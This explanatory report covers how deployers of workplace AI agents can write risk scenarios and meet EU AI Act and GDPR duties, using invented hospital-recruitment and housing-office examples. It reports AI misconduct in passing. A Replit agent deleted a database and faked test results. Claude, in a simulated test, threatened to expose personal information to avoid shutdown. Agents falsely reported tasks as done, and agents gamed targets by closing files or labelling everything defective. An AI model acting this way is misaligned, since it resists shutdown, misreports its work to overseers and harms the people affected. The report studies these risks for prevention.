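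The categories can also hide the cause of a failure. In one incident, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results that concealed the loss. The Top 10 puts this under rogue agents. *Threats and Mitigations* puts it under supply chain attacks, even though it attributes the failure to unchecked instructions, unrestricted tools and poor separation between test and live systems. The more useful lesson for a hospital is to keep an agent it is still testing away from the real applicant database. A hospital that looked only at the labels might instead conclude that it needed protection from rogue agents or bad suppliers.

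### Examining one action with a safety-engineering method

*Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) does not require an attacker or a broken component. Engineers use it for systems such as aircraft and autonomous vehicles, and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes its recent use on the most advanced AI. The method treats a system as a hierarchy of controllers, each of which acts on whatever is below it and receives feedback about the result. At the hospital, a recruiter controls the agent, and the agent controls the progress of each application.

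The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as a qualified nurse losing the chance of a job. The analyst then identifies hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. One hazard is that the agent treats an applicant as withdrawn when she still wants the job. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that the agent must not treat applicants as withdrawn unless they have said they are withdrawing.

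The analyst then asks how each control action could be unsafe, using STPA's four standard possibilities. The table applies them to one action, sending a rejection email.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example | Possible cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not act when it should | Unsuccessful applicants hear nothing and keep waiting | The email tool fails, but the agent marks the task as done | Staff get a weekly list of applicants without an answer |
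| The agent acts when it should not | It rejects a nurse who is qualified | It does not recognise a foreign qualification | A recruiter checks every rejection based on qualifications |
| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | It rejects a nurse an hour after inviting her, during her shift | It treats silence as withdrawal because the slots must be full by Friday | The agent sends a recruiter the names of people who have not replied |
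| It stops too soon or continues too long | It keeps rejecting people after the hospital reopens the vacancy | It works from an old copy of the vacancy list | The agent checks the vacancy before each email |

Using the third row, the analyst can find the scenario about night-shift nurses without having thought of it in advance, just by asking what would happen if the agent sent the right kind of email at the wrong time. The last possibility applies to actions that continue over time, which here means sending a batch of emails.

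For each unsafe action, the analyst then works out why a controller might take it. Missing feedback is a common reason. The agent can detect that the nurse hasn't replied, but it has no information about her working hours. The same questions apply to the recruiter, whose control action is to approve or stop a rejection. She might approve it without reading the CV, or stop it after the email has gone out.

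Analysing actions one at a time can still miss harms that arise from combining them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. It can list events, change them and send email, all of which are reasonable permissions. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. With the user's approval, the agent moves the meeting. It then reveals the appointment in an email to the colleagues due to attend, even though no attacker is involved and every tool works correctly.

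To find such cases, Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA to start with people. The analyst lists the agent's users and anyone else it affects, then writes down what each group values. Each value becomes a possible loss. The user values privacy and could lose it, and the colleagues value timely information and could miss a change. The analyst then looks for behaviour that would cause each loss, decides which losses matter enough to address, and writes requirements. For example, the calendar agent must leave private information out of notifications unless the user authorises it, and must tell every participant promptly about a change.

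The team has tested its approach only in a formal model of the tools, not in a working office. It also limits the approach to agents with a specific task, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that might do anything. This gives the hospital a practical reason to prefer a recruitment agent to a general office assistant. If it uses a general assistant, it could write separate scenarios for each permitted task and block the rest.

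STPA takes a lot of skilled work, so analysts may want to give some of it to a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool for this and applies STPA to it. The hazards it identifies include a misleading system description that steers the analysis and a report released with unresolved errors. The first hazard also applies to prompts for workplace scenarios. If the recruitment firm says its agent "helps recruiters choose", the model's scenarios may leave out what happens when the agent rejects applicants by itself.

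### Starting from the law's categories

In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) started partly from legal categories to build a test for agents in a simulated office. Their 135 risk scenarios fall into three levels. Another 22 scenarios contain only harmless requests, to check that a model isn't simply refusing to work.

| Level | Categories | Risk scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns of agent behaviour | Falsifying records, bypassing controls, expanding the scope of a task, yielding to social pressure | 85 |
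| The AI Act | Regulated products in Annex I and high-risk areas in Annex III, such as employment | 20 |
| The Code of Practice | Cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse | 30 |

Across nine models, the agent left a file in an unsafe state in 44.4% of the scored cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, 92.9%. The hospital can't use these figures as failure rates for its own agent, because the scenarios deliberately ask for something unsafe. The wide range suggests that the recruitment firm should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model.

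A deployer can also combine the taxonomy's levels. The hospital would take employment from the AI Act and go through the four patterns of behaviour. An agent that expands its task might start rejecting applicants when its job was only to book interviews. An agent that falsifies a record might write "applicant withdrew" beside the name of a nurse who hadn't replied. A recruiter who checked the database would see nothing wrong, so this scenario needs a different check from the early rejection, such as a copy of the applicant's message beside every recorded withdrawal.

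Legal categories help an organisation show that it has covered the areas a regulator will ask about. They are less reliable for finding everything that could go wrong. The 20 scenarios based on the AI Act must cover both regulated products and all the high-risk areas, so each receives little attention. The benchmark also leaves out harmful manipulation, the fourth risk that the Code requires developers to assess. A harm can also be serious for one person without fitting any category, as the leaked medical appointment shows.

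### A template for one scenario

Whatever the starting point, the scenario should be specific enough to test or prevent. The following seven fields are usually enough.

| Field | Question to answer | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What happens just before the agent goes wrong? | The timing and causes in STPA; threat lists; people who do the work |
| Agent action | What exactly does the agent do, and with which tool? | The action inventory |
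| Permission that allows it | Which access right or setting makes the action possible? | The action inventory and the system's configuration |
| Affected people | Who bears the consequences, including people who never use the agent? | The list of people and what they value |
| Harm | What do they lose, and can anyone restore it? | Losses in STPA; legal categories |
| Existing check | Who or what would stop it now, and how much time do they have? | Observation of staff at work |
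| Sign that it is happening | What would somebody see or count if it occurred tomorrow? | Logs, complaints and samples of decisions |

The trigger should be an event that a tester can set up, such as a deadline, an unusual document or a full inbox. A trigger like "The AI makes an error" could introduce any scenario and gives the tester nothing to reproduce.

A scenario should describe the harm to a person, because "inaccurate output" could mean a spelling mistake or a lost career. La Malfa and colleagues found some support for this when 26 workers classified risks using the team's workplace categories and two other sets. For a case of wrongly prescribed medication, a family doctor preferred the workplace categories because they made the danger to the patient clear. The other sets drew attention to data or the technical fault. The workplace set won 54 of its 130 comparisons with a set designed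 for generative AI, lost 30 and tied 46, so the preference was modest.

It is better to describe how people carry out the existing check than to state the organisation's policy, as many records do (for example, "a recruiter reviews all rejections"). If the recruiter has fifty rejections to approve before lunch and spends ten seconds on each, the scenario should include that. Timing also matters, since a review on Monday can't stop an email sent the previous Friday.

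The sign should come from a source other than the agent's own account. Nannini and colleagues cite experiments in which agents reported finishing a task when the system they were working on showed that they had not. The hospital could instead count the rejections that come less than a day after an invitation. It could then see a rise in that number before anyone complained.

The template has no field for probability, but an organisation can add an estimate after writing down the steps, when it can see which steps the estimate depends on. The four actions in the hospital's inventory and the four possibilities in STPA give 16 starting points, and the organisation doesn't need to complete all seven fields for each one. One line is enough for a late calendar invitation that a recruiter can correct, but a rejection or a permanently closed application warrants the full template.

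### What each method misses

The table compares the methods on one scenario, the early rejection of night-shift nurses. It gives a judgement, based on each method's steps, of how close that method would bring the hospital to identifying the scenario.

| Method | What it would bring to light | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Action inventory | The agent can reject applicants and close applications | Why it would do so too early |
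| Prompt based on job tasks | A recruiter relies on the agent and stops checking | Applicants' working hours, unless someone adds them to the prompt |
| OWASP's threats | The agent might pursue its goal in an unintended way; reviewers might be overloaded | An ordinary deadline as the trigger, because most examples involve an attacker |
| STPA | A rejection can be harmful because of its timing | Which applicants are most at risk, unless the analyst knows the workforce |
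| Legal categories | Recruitment is high-risk, and the agent might exceed its task | Timing, and harms outside the listed categories |

STPA comes closest but takes the most work per action. A small organisation could reasonably make the inventory first, then apply STPA's four possibilities to the actions that are hardest to reverse. The threat list is most useful for anything outsiders can send to the agent, such as a CV. Getting further scenarios from a language model takes little effort, and the organisation can use the legal categories near the end to check for gaps.

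The analyst could learn about night shifts from a ten-minute conversation with a ward manager, or from a nurse who once missed an interview because of a night shift, but not from any of these methods.

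## What deployers must write down

A scenario is useful to the hospital even if it stays in an analyst's notes. Whether the hospital must also put it in an official record depends on how the law classifies the agent and what kind of organisation the hospital is. The AI Act can require the hospital to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, monitor the agent and keep logs. Data protection law can require another assessment, a duty that has applied since 2018.

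### When an agent counts as high-risk

Annex III covers eight broad areas, but only the specific uses listed under each are high-risk. The employment area covers recruiting people and managing their work. An agent that orders uniforms for new nurses does neither, even if the department that uses it also uses the recruitment agent. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as typical high-risk uses.

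The most detailed official reading of these rules is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to *AI Act*, a calendar from the law firm Arendt. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, so deployers should check for one before relying on details in the draft.

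In the draft, the European Commission starts from the system's intended purpose and does not consider at this stage whether a person supervises it. A recruiter who approves every rejection may prevent most wrongful ones, but the hospital's agent is still high-risk. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so having that oversight does not remove a system from the category.

There is a narrow way out, which the Commission calls the filter. A provider can exempt an Annex III system if it is intended only for one of these four kinds of task:

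- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group
- improving finished human work, such as flagging contradictions in a written decision
- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as inconsistent grading by a teacher, without replacing or influencing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
- preparing for an assessment, such as finding the legal provisions an official will need

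A system that scores or ranks material, or labels it "useful" or "less useful", does more than a procedural task, and one that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for it. The filter is also never available to a system that *profiles* people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their likely performance at work. The hospital's agent ranks applicants by suitability, which is both more than a procedural task and a form of profiling, so it does not qualify for the filter.

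The recruitment firm might try to avoid this result by splitting its product into three agents: one to extract data from CVs, one to compare applicants and one to send emails. The Commission would assess the three together if their joint output influences decisions about individuals. One passage in the draft limits this rule to linked actions that serve a high-risk purpose, but a later passage could be read as denying the filter to any component of an agentic system. The narrower reading makes more sense, because otherwise a tool that detects duplicate files would become high-risk merely by working alongside an unrelated agent. The final version should make clear which reading applies.

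The provider carries out this assessment and must document it before selling the system. Authorities can request the document, but the Act gives deployers no equivalent right, even though their duties depend on its result. The hospital should therefore ask for a copy before it signs a contract.

### General-purpose agents and disclaimers

A disclaimer alone does not keep a general-purpose office assistant out of the high-risk category. Under the draft, the European Commission would also look at the provider's instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents. Terms of service that ban the assistant's use in hiring do little to avoid that classification if the brochure shows a recruiter using it to compare candidates.

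If the exclusion is clear and consistent, a hospital that uses the assistant for hiring anyway takes on the provider's duties. The consequences for the hospital can therefore differ greatly depending on the wording of the provider's advertisements. A deployer that relies on those materials should keep dated copies, because a provider can change a web page quickly.

### When the duties begin

Under the original Act, most high-risk rules would have applied from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them with a July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

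| Date | What applies to deployers |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most prohibited practices; the duty to support staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, for instance about deepfakes |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III, including Articles 26 and 27 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, under Annex I |
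| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

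The grace period for systems already on the market covers deployers as well as providers, so a private employer may have no high-risk duties while it uses an older design. Deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public hospital could have more than two and a half extra years to complete its fundamental rights impact assessment, but it would gain little by waiting, because data protection law already requires it to examine many of the same risks.

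### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Most deployers of high-risk systems never have to do this assessment. The amended text of Article 27, in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, limits the duty to the following deployers of Annex III systems:

- public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, except where the system is for critical infrastructure
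- any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance

A public hospital that uses the agent to hire nurses must do the assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same agent to hire cashiers does not have to, even if it rejects ten times as many people. The distinction reflects the special obligations of public services, but it is a poor guide to where agents will affect the most job applicants.

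The assessment has six elements. The last column shows brief entries for the hospital, which a real record would expand.

| Element | What the deployer must describe | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The process in which it will use the system, in line with the intended purpose | The agent ranks nurses, books interviews and proposes rejections |
| (b) | How long and how often it will use the system | Daily, for a one-year contract |
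| (c) | The categories of people and groups likely to be affected in this setting | Applicants, especially nurses on night shifts; patients on short-staffed wards |
| (d) | The specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account the provider's information | The agent treats a late reply as withdrawal, and a qualified nurse loses an interview |
| (e) | How it will carry out human oversight, according to the instructions for use | A named recruiter approves each rejection and can see the applicant's messages |
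| (f) | What it will do if the risks materialise, including internal governance and complaints | HR reopens the application and holds a slot until the complaint is resolved |

The work of the other two organisations is supposed to reach the deployer through element (d). If the developer warns that its model acts too early under a deadline, the recruitment firm should test for early rejections and describe when they occur in its instructions for use. The hospital must take those instructions into account when it writes element (d). They also shape element (e), so anything the provider leaves out can weaken two of the six answers.

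The hospital can take the provider's instructions "into account" without copying them, and following the order of the elements helps it do so. If it first lists the people affected and then considers how the agent could harm each group, it may find scenarios that are missing from the instructions. Starting with the provider's list of risks would probably lead it to adopt the provider's idea of who is affected.

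Article 27 leaves out several things that a good scenario needs. The deployer does not have to estimate how likely or severe a harm is, or identify the tool or permission that makes it possible. Element (f) covers what happens after a risk materialises, and the only preventive measure on the list is human oversight. Under a literal reading, the hospital could complete all six elements without considering whether the agent needs permission to close applications, but it should include that decision anyway.

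The duty applies to the first use of the system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider has carried out. This means a hospital group need not start again at every site, but a provider could also write one assessment for all its customers and leave out whatever is specific to each. The deployer must update the record if it considers any of the six elements to have changed. For an agent, a new tool or a wider permission will usually change at least elements (a) and (d), though neither tools nor permissions appear by name in the list.

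The deployer then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results and submits the completed template. Article 27 does not require the deployer to wait for approval. Most public authorities must also register their use of an Annex III system in an EU database and include a summary of the assessment. Under the 2026 amendment, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which may request it from the deployer if necessary. An equality body investigating the hospital could therefore compare the groups in element (c) with the people who complained.

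Breaches of Article 26 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but Article 27 is not in the Act's main list of breaches that carry such fines. The 2026 amendment added some of the provider's cooperation duties to that list, but not Article 27. EU countries must set their own penalties for other infringements, so the penalty for skipping the Article 27 assessment may vary between countries.

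### The official template

The AI Office must supply the template. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft questionnaire, so the wording may change. The amended Article 27 already requires the template to help deployers meet their duties "in a simplified manner", including through an automated tool, and to let them refer to or reuse parts of a data protection impact assessment where relevant.

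Other organisations have produced their own methods. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* takes public bodies through five phases and includes a questionnaire. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers ethics advice for EU-funded researchers and states that it is not official guidance. A hospital could use either to think through its answers, but would still have to submit them in the AI Office's format.

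### Monitoring and logs

Article 26 applies to every deployer of a high-risk system, including the supermarket chain. The deployer must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people, including job applicants, when such a system helps make decisions about them.

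The deployer must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. It must make further reports about certain risks and serious incidents. Article 26 includes no monitoring form and does not specify how often to monitor. A sensible minimum for the hospital would be a named person, a date for each review and a list, taken from its scenarios, of signs to count.

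*Logs* are the records a system creates automatically as it runs. A deployer must keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for recruitment, because a rejected nurse might learn only in the seventh month that colleagues with weaker applications got interviews. If the hospital had already deleted the logs, it could no longer show why the agent had rejected her.

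The phrase "under its control" matters when the agent runs on the recruitment firm's servers. The provider must keep the logs it controls, but the hospital may be able to see only a list of completed tasks. The contract should specify who stores the logs, how long they are kept and how quickly the hospital can obtain them. The final status "rejected" is not enough to reconstruct what happened, so a useful log for an agent shows each tool call, the information available at that moment and the name of anyone who approved the action.

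People may also need this information themselves because, as TechRound notes, somebody affected by a decision with legal effects can request an explanation. The hospital can hardly explain the agent's role in a rejection if nobody recorded whether the recruiter changed the agent's proposal or accepted it.

The amendment left Article 26 unchanged, but the Commission must now issue guidelines on it, with particular attention to smaller companies and local public authorities. The guidelines could answer some of the practical questions about monitoring that the Act leaves open.

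### The data protection impact assessment

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a data protection impact assessment when the planned use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. One example in the regulation is a systematic, extensive and automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An agent that ranks job applicants and rejects some of them fits this description closely. The duty doesn't depend on the AI Act's categories, so it very probably applies to the supermarket chain too.

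The assessment must contain at least four things:

1. a systematic description of the data processing and its purposes
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate
3. an assessment of the risks to the people whose data the organisation uses
4. the measures that will address those risks

The organisation must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and seek the views of the affected people where appropriate. If a high risk remains despite the measures, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it begins processing the data.

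DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form that combines both assessments, shows how much work they can involve. Its data protection sections cover the legal basis for using the data, how much is collected, how long it is stored, its accuracy, and people's rights to see, correct or erase their data. It also has separate sections for deciding whether each assessment is necessary.

| | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
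|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk | First use of certain high-risk AI systems by certain deployers |
| People covered | Those whose data the organisation uses | Everyone likely to be affected, whether or not the system uses their data |
| Whether the use is necessary | Required | Not among the six elements |
| Measures to prevent harm | Required | Human oversight only |
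| If a high risk remains | Consult the data protection authority first | No equivalent step |
| Where the result goes | Stays with the organisation unless the authority needs it | The market surveillance authority |

The two assessments overlap most in their descriptions of the process and the risks to applicants. Under Article 26, deployers must use the provider's instructions for the data protection impact assessment as well, so the same warning about early rejections can inform both. The 2026 amendment lets the hospital cite or copy the relevant parts of the first assessment in the second.

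Copying the whole data protection assessment into the fundamental rights impact assessment would leave out some of the people affected. Patients on a ward without enough nurses belong in element (c) of the fundamental rights impact assessment, even though the recruitment data is not about them. In the data protection assessment, the hospital must also explain why it needs an agent to rank applicants at all, which Article 27 largely does not require.

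Human oversight also belongs in both. In *Double Agents*, data protection officers Browne, Capel and colleagues (2026) point out that the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR can each require it for the same agent. They doubt that a reviewer can keep up with an agent that makes many small decisions a minute, especially if it can choose a tool nobody expected.

Deployers who look for bias may have to keep a further record. Under the amendment, they may exceptionally use sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health, if strictly necessary to detect or correct certain biases. They must record why they needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or reached the end of the storage period. The hospital can compare night-shift and day-shift nurses without this exception, because working hours are not in themselves legally sensitive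 data.

### If the agent is not high-risk

If the hospital uses an agent only to sort suppliers' invoices, it has no duties under Articles 26 and 27, and the AI Act doesn't require a written list of scenarios. The Act's prohibitions still apply, and the hospital must still support its staff's understanding of AI. The amendment softened that duty, so employers must take measures but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The Act doesn't require a record of these measures, but a short training log would be an easy way to prove that the hospital took them.

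Transparency duties also apply to some agents. Providers must generally design agents that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*, deployers must inform people about deepfakes, certain AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, and systems that recognise emotions or categorise people biometrically.

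Data protection law may be a larger burden for deployers than the EU AI Act. An agent that reads every employee's email to draft replies might fall outside the Act's Annex III and still need a data protection impact assessment. An agent that can pay invoices but uses little personal data may need no formal assessment, even though one mistake could cost the hospital a lot of money. Legal classification is therefore a poor way to decide which agents need a scenario.

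An organisation has to know which agents it has before it can apply any of these rules. Browne and colleagues warn about agents that staff introduce without management's knowledge and that keep running after everyone has forgotten them. A simple register of each agent's owner, purpose and permissions would address this problem with little effort. It would also show when somebody moves an agent from invoices to job applications.

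### Three voluntary methods

Organisations that need more structure than the Act provides, or have no duty under it, can turn to voluntary guidance such as the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. Under the framework, an organisation first decides whether a task is suitable for an agent. It considers what would make a mistake more serious, such as access to sensitive data, the power to change records and not just read them, and irreversible actions. It also considers what would make a mistake more likely, such as greater autonomy or a more complex task. It then limits the agent's tools and permissions before addressing human accountability, technical controls and guidance for users.

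The Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile, from the University of California, Berkeley, followed in February 2026. It is a companion to Berkeley's profile for general-purpose models and uses the four functions of the US government's AI risk framework. The organisation assigns responsibility and sets its tolerance for risk (*govern*), identifies risks in their setting (*map*), tests and tracks them (*measure*), and decides what to do about them, which can include shutting an agent down (*manage*). The profile covers developers as well as deployers and addresses risks such as loss of control and harmful interaction between agents.

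ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from 2025, gives guidance on impact assessments for all kinds of AI systems. An organisation following it describes the system, its data and model, its intended uses and foreseeable misuse, and where it will operate. The organisation then identifies the people and groups with an interest in the system, the benefits and harms to them, and measures for dealing with both. The standard includes an example template.

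| Method | First decision | Most useful to the hospital for | Main limitation for the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework | Is this task suitable for an agent? | Finding permissions to remove, such as closing applications | Less detail about particular groups of applicants |
| Berkeley's profile | Who is responsible, and how much risk is acceptable? | Setting a limit on wrongful rejections before testing | Much of it addresses more capable agents and larger organisations |
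| ISO/IEC 42005 | What is the system, and which assessment does it need? | Finding affected people, including patients | Not designed specifically for agents |

The methods are compatible, but few small organisations will want to follow all three. Singapore's questions about reversibility and access are probably the best place for the hospital to start, because the answers can lead directly to a change in the agent's settings. The hospital could then use the ISO approach to identify the people for element (c). Berkeley's profile becomes more useful if the hospital builds its own agents or runs several that interact. None of these documents replaces the assessments that EU law requires, and following them does not create a legal presumption that the hospital complies with the AI Act.

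### Whether standard forms help

Any form can lead deployers to give answers that would fit every organisation. The hospital might write that "applicants may experience bias", "a human reviews all decisions" and "complaints go to HR". These answers would fill three boxes but leave out the one-hour deadline, the recruiter with fifty rejections to approve and the nurse asleep after a shift. An automated questionnaire could make this worse if it suggests standard wording that a busy manager only has to accept.

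Scoring systems can also hide a serious effect on one right by averaging it with the others. Suppose the hospital rates the effect on five rights from 1 to 4, giving non-discrimination a 4 and the other four rights a 1. The average is 1.6, which looks low. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method in which EU-funded researchers rate likelihood and severity separately for each right, on four levels, without numerical scores or averaging. This keeps a serious effect on one right visible, though the person completing the form still has to judge what each level means.

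The first argument for standard forms is cost. A small clinic cannot hire a human rights lawyer for each new product, and FRA's interviews suggest that many organisations don't know how to begin. Catalonia's data protection authority has released a free desktop program for the assessment. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that it runs on Windows, macOS and Linux and rates four risk indicators for each affected right. Even a mediocre first draft from such a tool is probably better than no assessment.

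An equally good reason to use a standard form is that it makes answers comparable. If fifty hospitals use the same recruitment agent and submit the same form, an authority can compare their answers to element (c). It may find that only three hospitals named night-shift nurses, and ask the other forty-seven why they did not. Identical paragraphs in many submissions would also show that someone had copied them from the provider. A standard form encourages generic answers, but it can also help expose them, because both patterns are harder to see in free-form reports.

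In a single amendment, the EU legislature kept the template for deployers, required a simplified documentation form for smaller providers, and dropped the plan for a compulsory template for providers' monitoring after sale. Its stated reason for dropping that plan was to let providers adapt monitoring to their own organisations. The Commission must still publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. It is reasonable to require a template for deployers but not for monitoring, because an authority needs to compare assessments of similar uses, while the right way to monitor an agent varies more with the product.

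Human rights organisations have mostly asked for a better process around the form rather than its removal. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI, 2025) welcomed the template but recommended public consultation on its contents and guidance on how to carry out the assessment. *Proposing PaFRIA*, a preprint proposing a participatory method, notes that recital 96 of the Act suggests involving stakeholders. However, the six elements do not require the hospital to consult its nurses.

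That omission probably matters more than the layout of the template. A standard form works best when the questions are fixed and the answers require facts that only the deployer can supply. For the risk of early rejection, the hospital could attach its full scenario to element (d), name the permission that makes the rejection possible, and state how many decisions each recruiter reviews in an hour. It could also record which nurses it consulted and what it changed as a result. None of this requires a specialist, but a manager would find it hard to fill in without having looked at how the agent works on the hospital's own vacancies.

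## A worked example: an agent in a city housing office

Suppose a city's housing office receives 12,000 applications a year for housing assistance and uses an agent to process them. The agent reads each application, checks it against the population and income registers, writes to applicants for missing papers, closes files that stay incomplete, and drafts decisions for an official to sign. The office offers subsidised flats in order of application date, so an applicant whose file the agent closes goes to the back of the queue if she reapplies. The office, its agent and all the figures about them are invented.

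The setting is realistic, though. According to the OECD's *Agentic AI Hub* (2026), a German federal programme launched in March 2026 paired 17 municipalities with 10 start-ups for 18 pilot projects on tasks including housing benefit. DigitalService, which builds digital services for the German government, puts the number of pilots at 20.

### From the pathway to the applicants

The developer of the agent's model starts with a general pathway in which the agent reaches its target by means its user would not accept. Gardhouse and colleagues describe experimental evidence for this pathway from a test in which Anthropic placed Claude in a simulated company and gave it a broad goal, such as promoting US industrial competitiveness. Claude read in the company's emails that managers planned to shut it down and threatened to reveal unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the plan.

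A hypothetical example from La Malfa and colleagues is closer to office life. An agent that checks the quality of goods could maximize its detection score by labeling every item defective, which would halt production. This could happen without any hidden aims if the agent's target left out something everybody took for granted.

| Level | Author | Description | What the author adds |
|---|---|---|---|
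| Pathway | Model developer | The agent reaches its target by means its user would not accept | A tendency seen in tests |
| System scenario | Software firm | The agent closes files to clear a backlog | The target counts open files, and the agent has permission to close them |
| Office scenario | Housing office | Applicants whose papers are late or in another language lose their place | Who sends papers late, and what a closed file costs them |

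The software firm can write its line without knowing anything about this city. It knows that the agent can reduce the number of open files by preparing a decision or by closing the file, and that closing is quicker. The housing office knows that some applicants wait weeks for a foreign authority to issue a certificate, and that the agent may fail to match other applicants' payslips to "proof of income" on its checklist because of the language they are in.

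A developer could find part of this in its own tests. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest giving an agent a long task, such as managing customer requests, and watching whether it starts to pursue its objective in problematic ways as conditions change. But they expect the Code of Practice's safeguards to work better against a single harmful action than against a strategy an agent adopts gradually. The housing agent's strategy would be hard to spot from individual files because each closure comes with a letter and a plausible reason.

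### Why the agent is high-risk

The examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page leave little doubt that the agent is high-risk. They include a system that evaluates applications for social housing by eligibility, urgency and priority, and one that checks applications for benefits against outside databases and generates a decision. Even a system that only flags applications for an official to investigate is high-risk, because a flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. Closing an incomplete file has a greater effect than flagging it because it stops the application altogether, though the software firm might describe it as clerical work.

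In the European Commission's view, a tool that only translates applications is exempt because the translation does not decide who is eligible. Translation might decide eligibility in this agent, because if the agent mistakes a foreign payslip for an irrelevant letter, it records the proof of income as missing and eventually closes the file. The office should therefore analyse translation together with the actions that follow it, even if a separate translation tool would be exempt.

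### The completed scenario

The office can now fill in the seven fields of the scenario template.

| Field | The housing office's entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Near the end of the month, the number of open files is above target. A paper that the agent requested is late, or has arrived in a language the agent does not match to its checklist |
| Agent action | It changes the file's status to "closed, incomplete" in the case system and sends a standard letter |
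| Permission that allows it | Write access to the status of a file, with no approval step |
| Affected people | Applicants waiting for papers from employers, courts or foreign authorities; applicants with papers in other languages; the families who would move with them |
| Harm | The applicant loses her original date and may wait years longer. The office can restore the date if somebody notices |
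| Existing check | Nobody looks at the file before it closes. The applicant has four weeks to object, but the letter is only in the city's official language |
| Sign that it is happening | Closures rise near the end of each month, and the post room receives papers for files that are already closed |

The existing check is the weakest entry. *Recital 58* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that people who apply for benefits such as housing assistance typically depend on them and are vulnerable in relation to the authority. Some will hesitate to challenge the office that decides whether they get a flat. The applicants most likely to lose their place are also among the least likely to understand the letter. A low number of objections would therefore be poor evidence that the closures were right, and the office learns more from counting papers that arrive too late.

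### How many files the agent would wrongly close

The office needs figures before it lets the agent close real files, so it runs the agent on last year's 12,000 applications in a copy of the case system, where no applicant can lose a place. The agent closes 1,800 of them (15%). Two officials then draw 200 of the closed files at random and compare each one with the original documents.

The officials need a definition of an error that they can apply consistently. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent allocating limited housing assistance may have to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities, so that no single allocation is clearly correct. Judging whether a file was complete is easier. The officials count a closure as wrong if the required paper had arrived or the applicant still had time to send it.

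They find 6 errors in the 200 files, or 3%. Applied to all the closures, this gives

> 1,800 × 0.03 = 54 wrongly closed files a year

or about one a week. Six is a small number, and another sample of 200 might easily have contained four errors or nine. Wilson's method, a standard formula for uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 6.4%. For 1,800 closures, that is roughly 25 to 115 files. The interval extends further above 54 than below it because an error rate cannot fall below zero.

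The overall error rate can hide a higher rate among the applicants named in the scenario. Suppose 300 of the 1,800 closures involved papers in another language. About 33 of these would be in the sample, and suppose they account for three of the six errors. Their error rate would then be 9%, against 2% for everyone else. But with only three errors in each group, the intervals run from about 3% to 24% and from 0.6% to 5%. These overlap, so the sample suggests a difference but is too small to confirm it. The office should draw a second sample that deliberately includes more of these files before deciding that they are no worse than the rest.

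### The closures that break no rule

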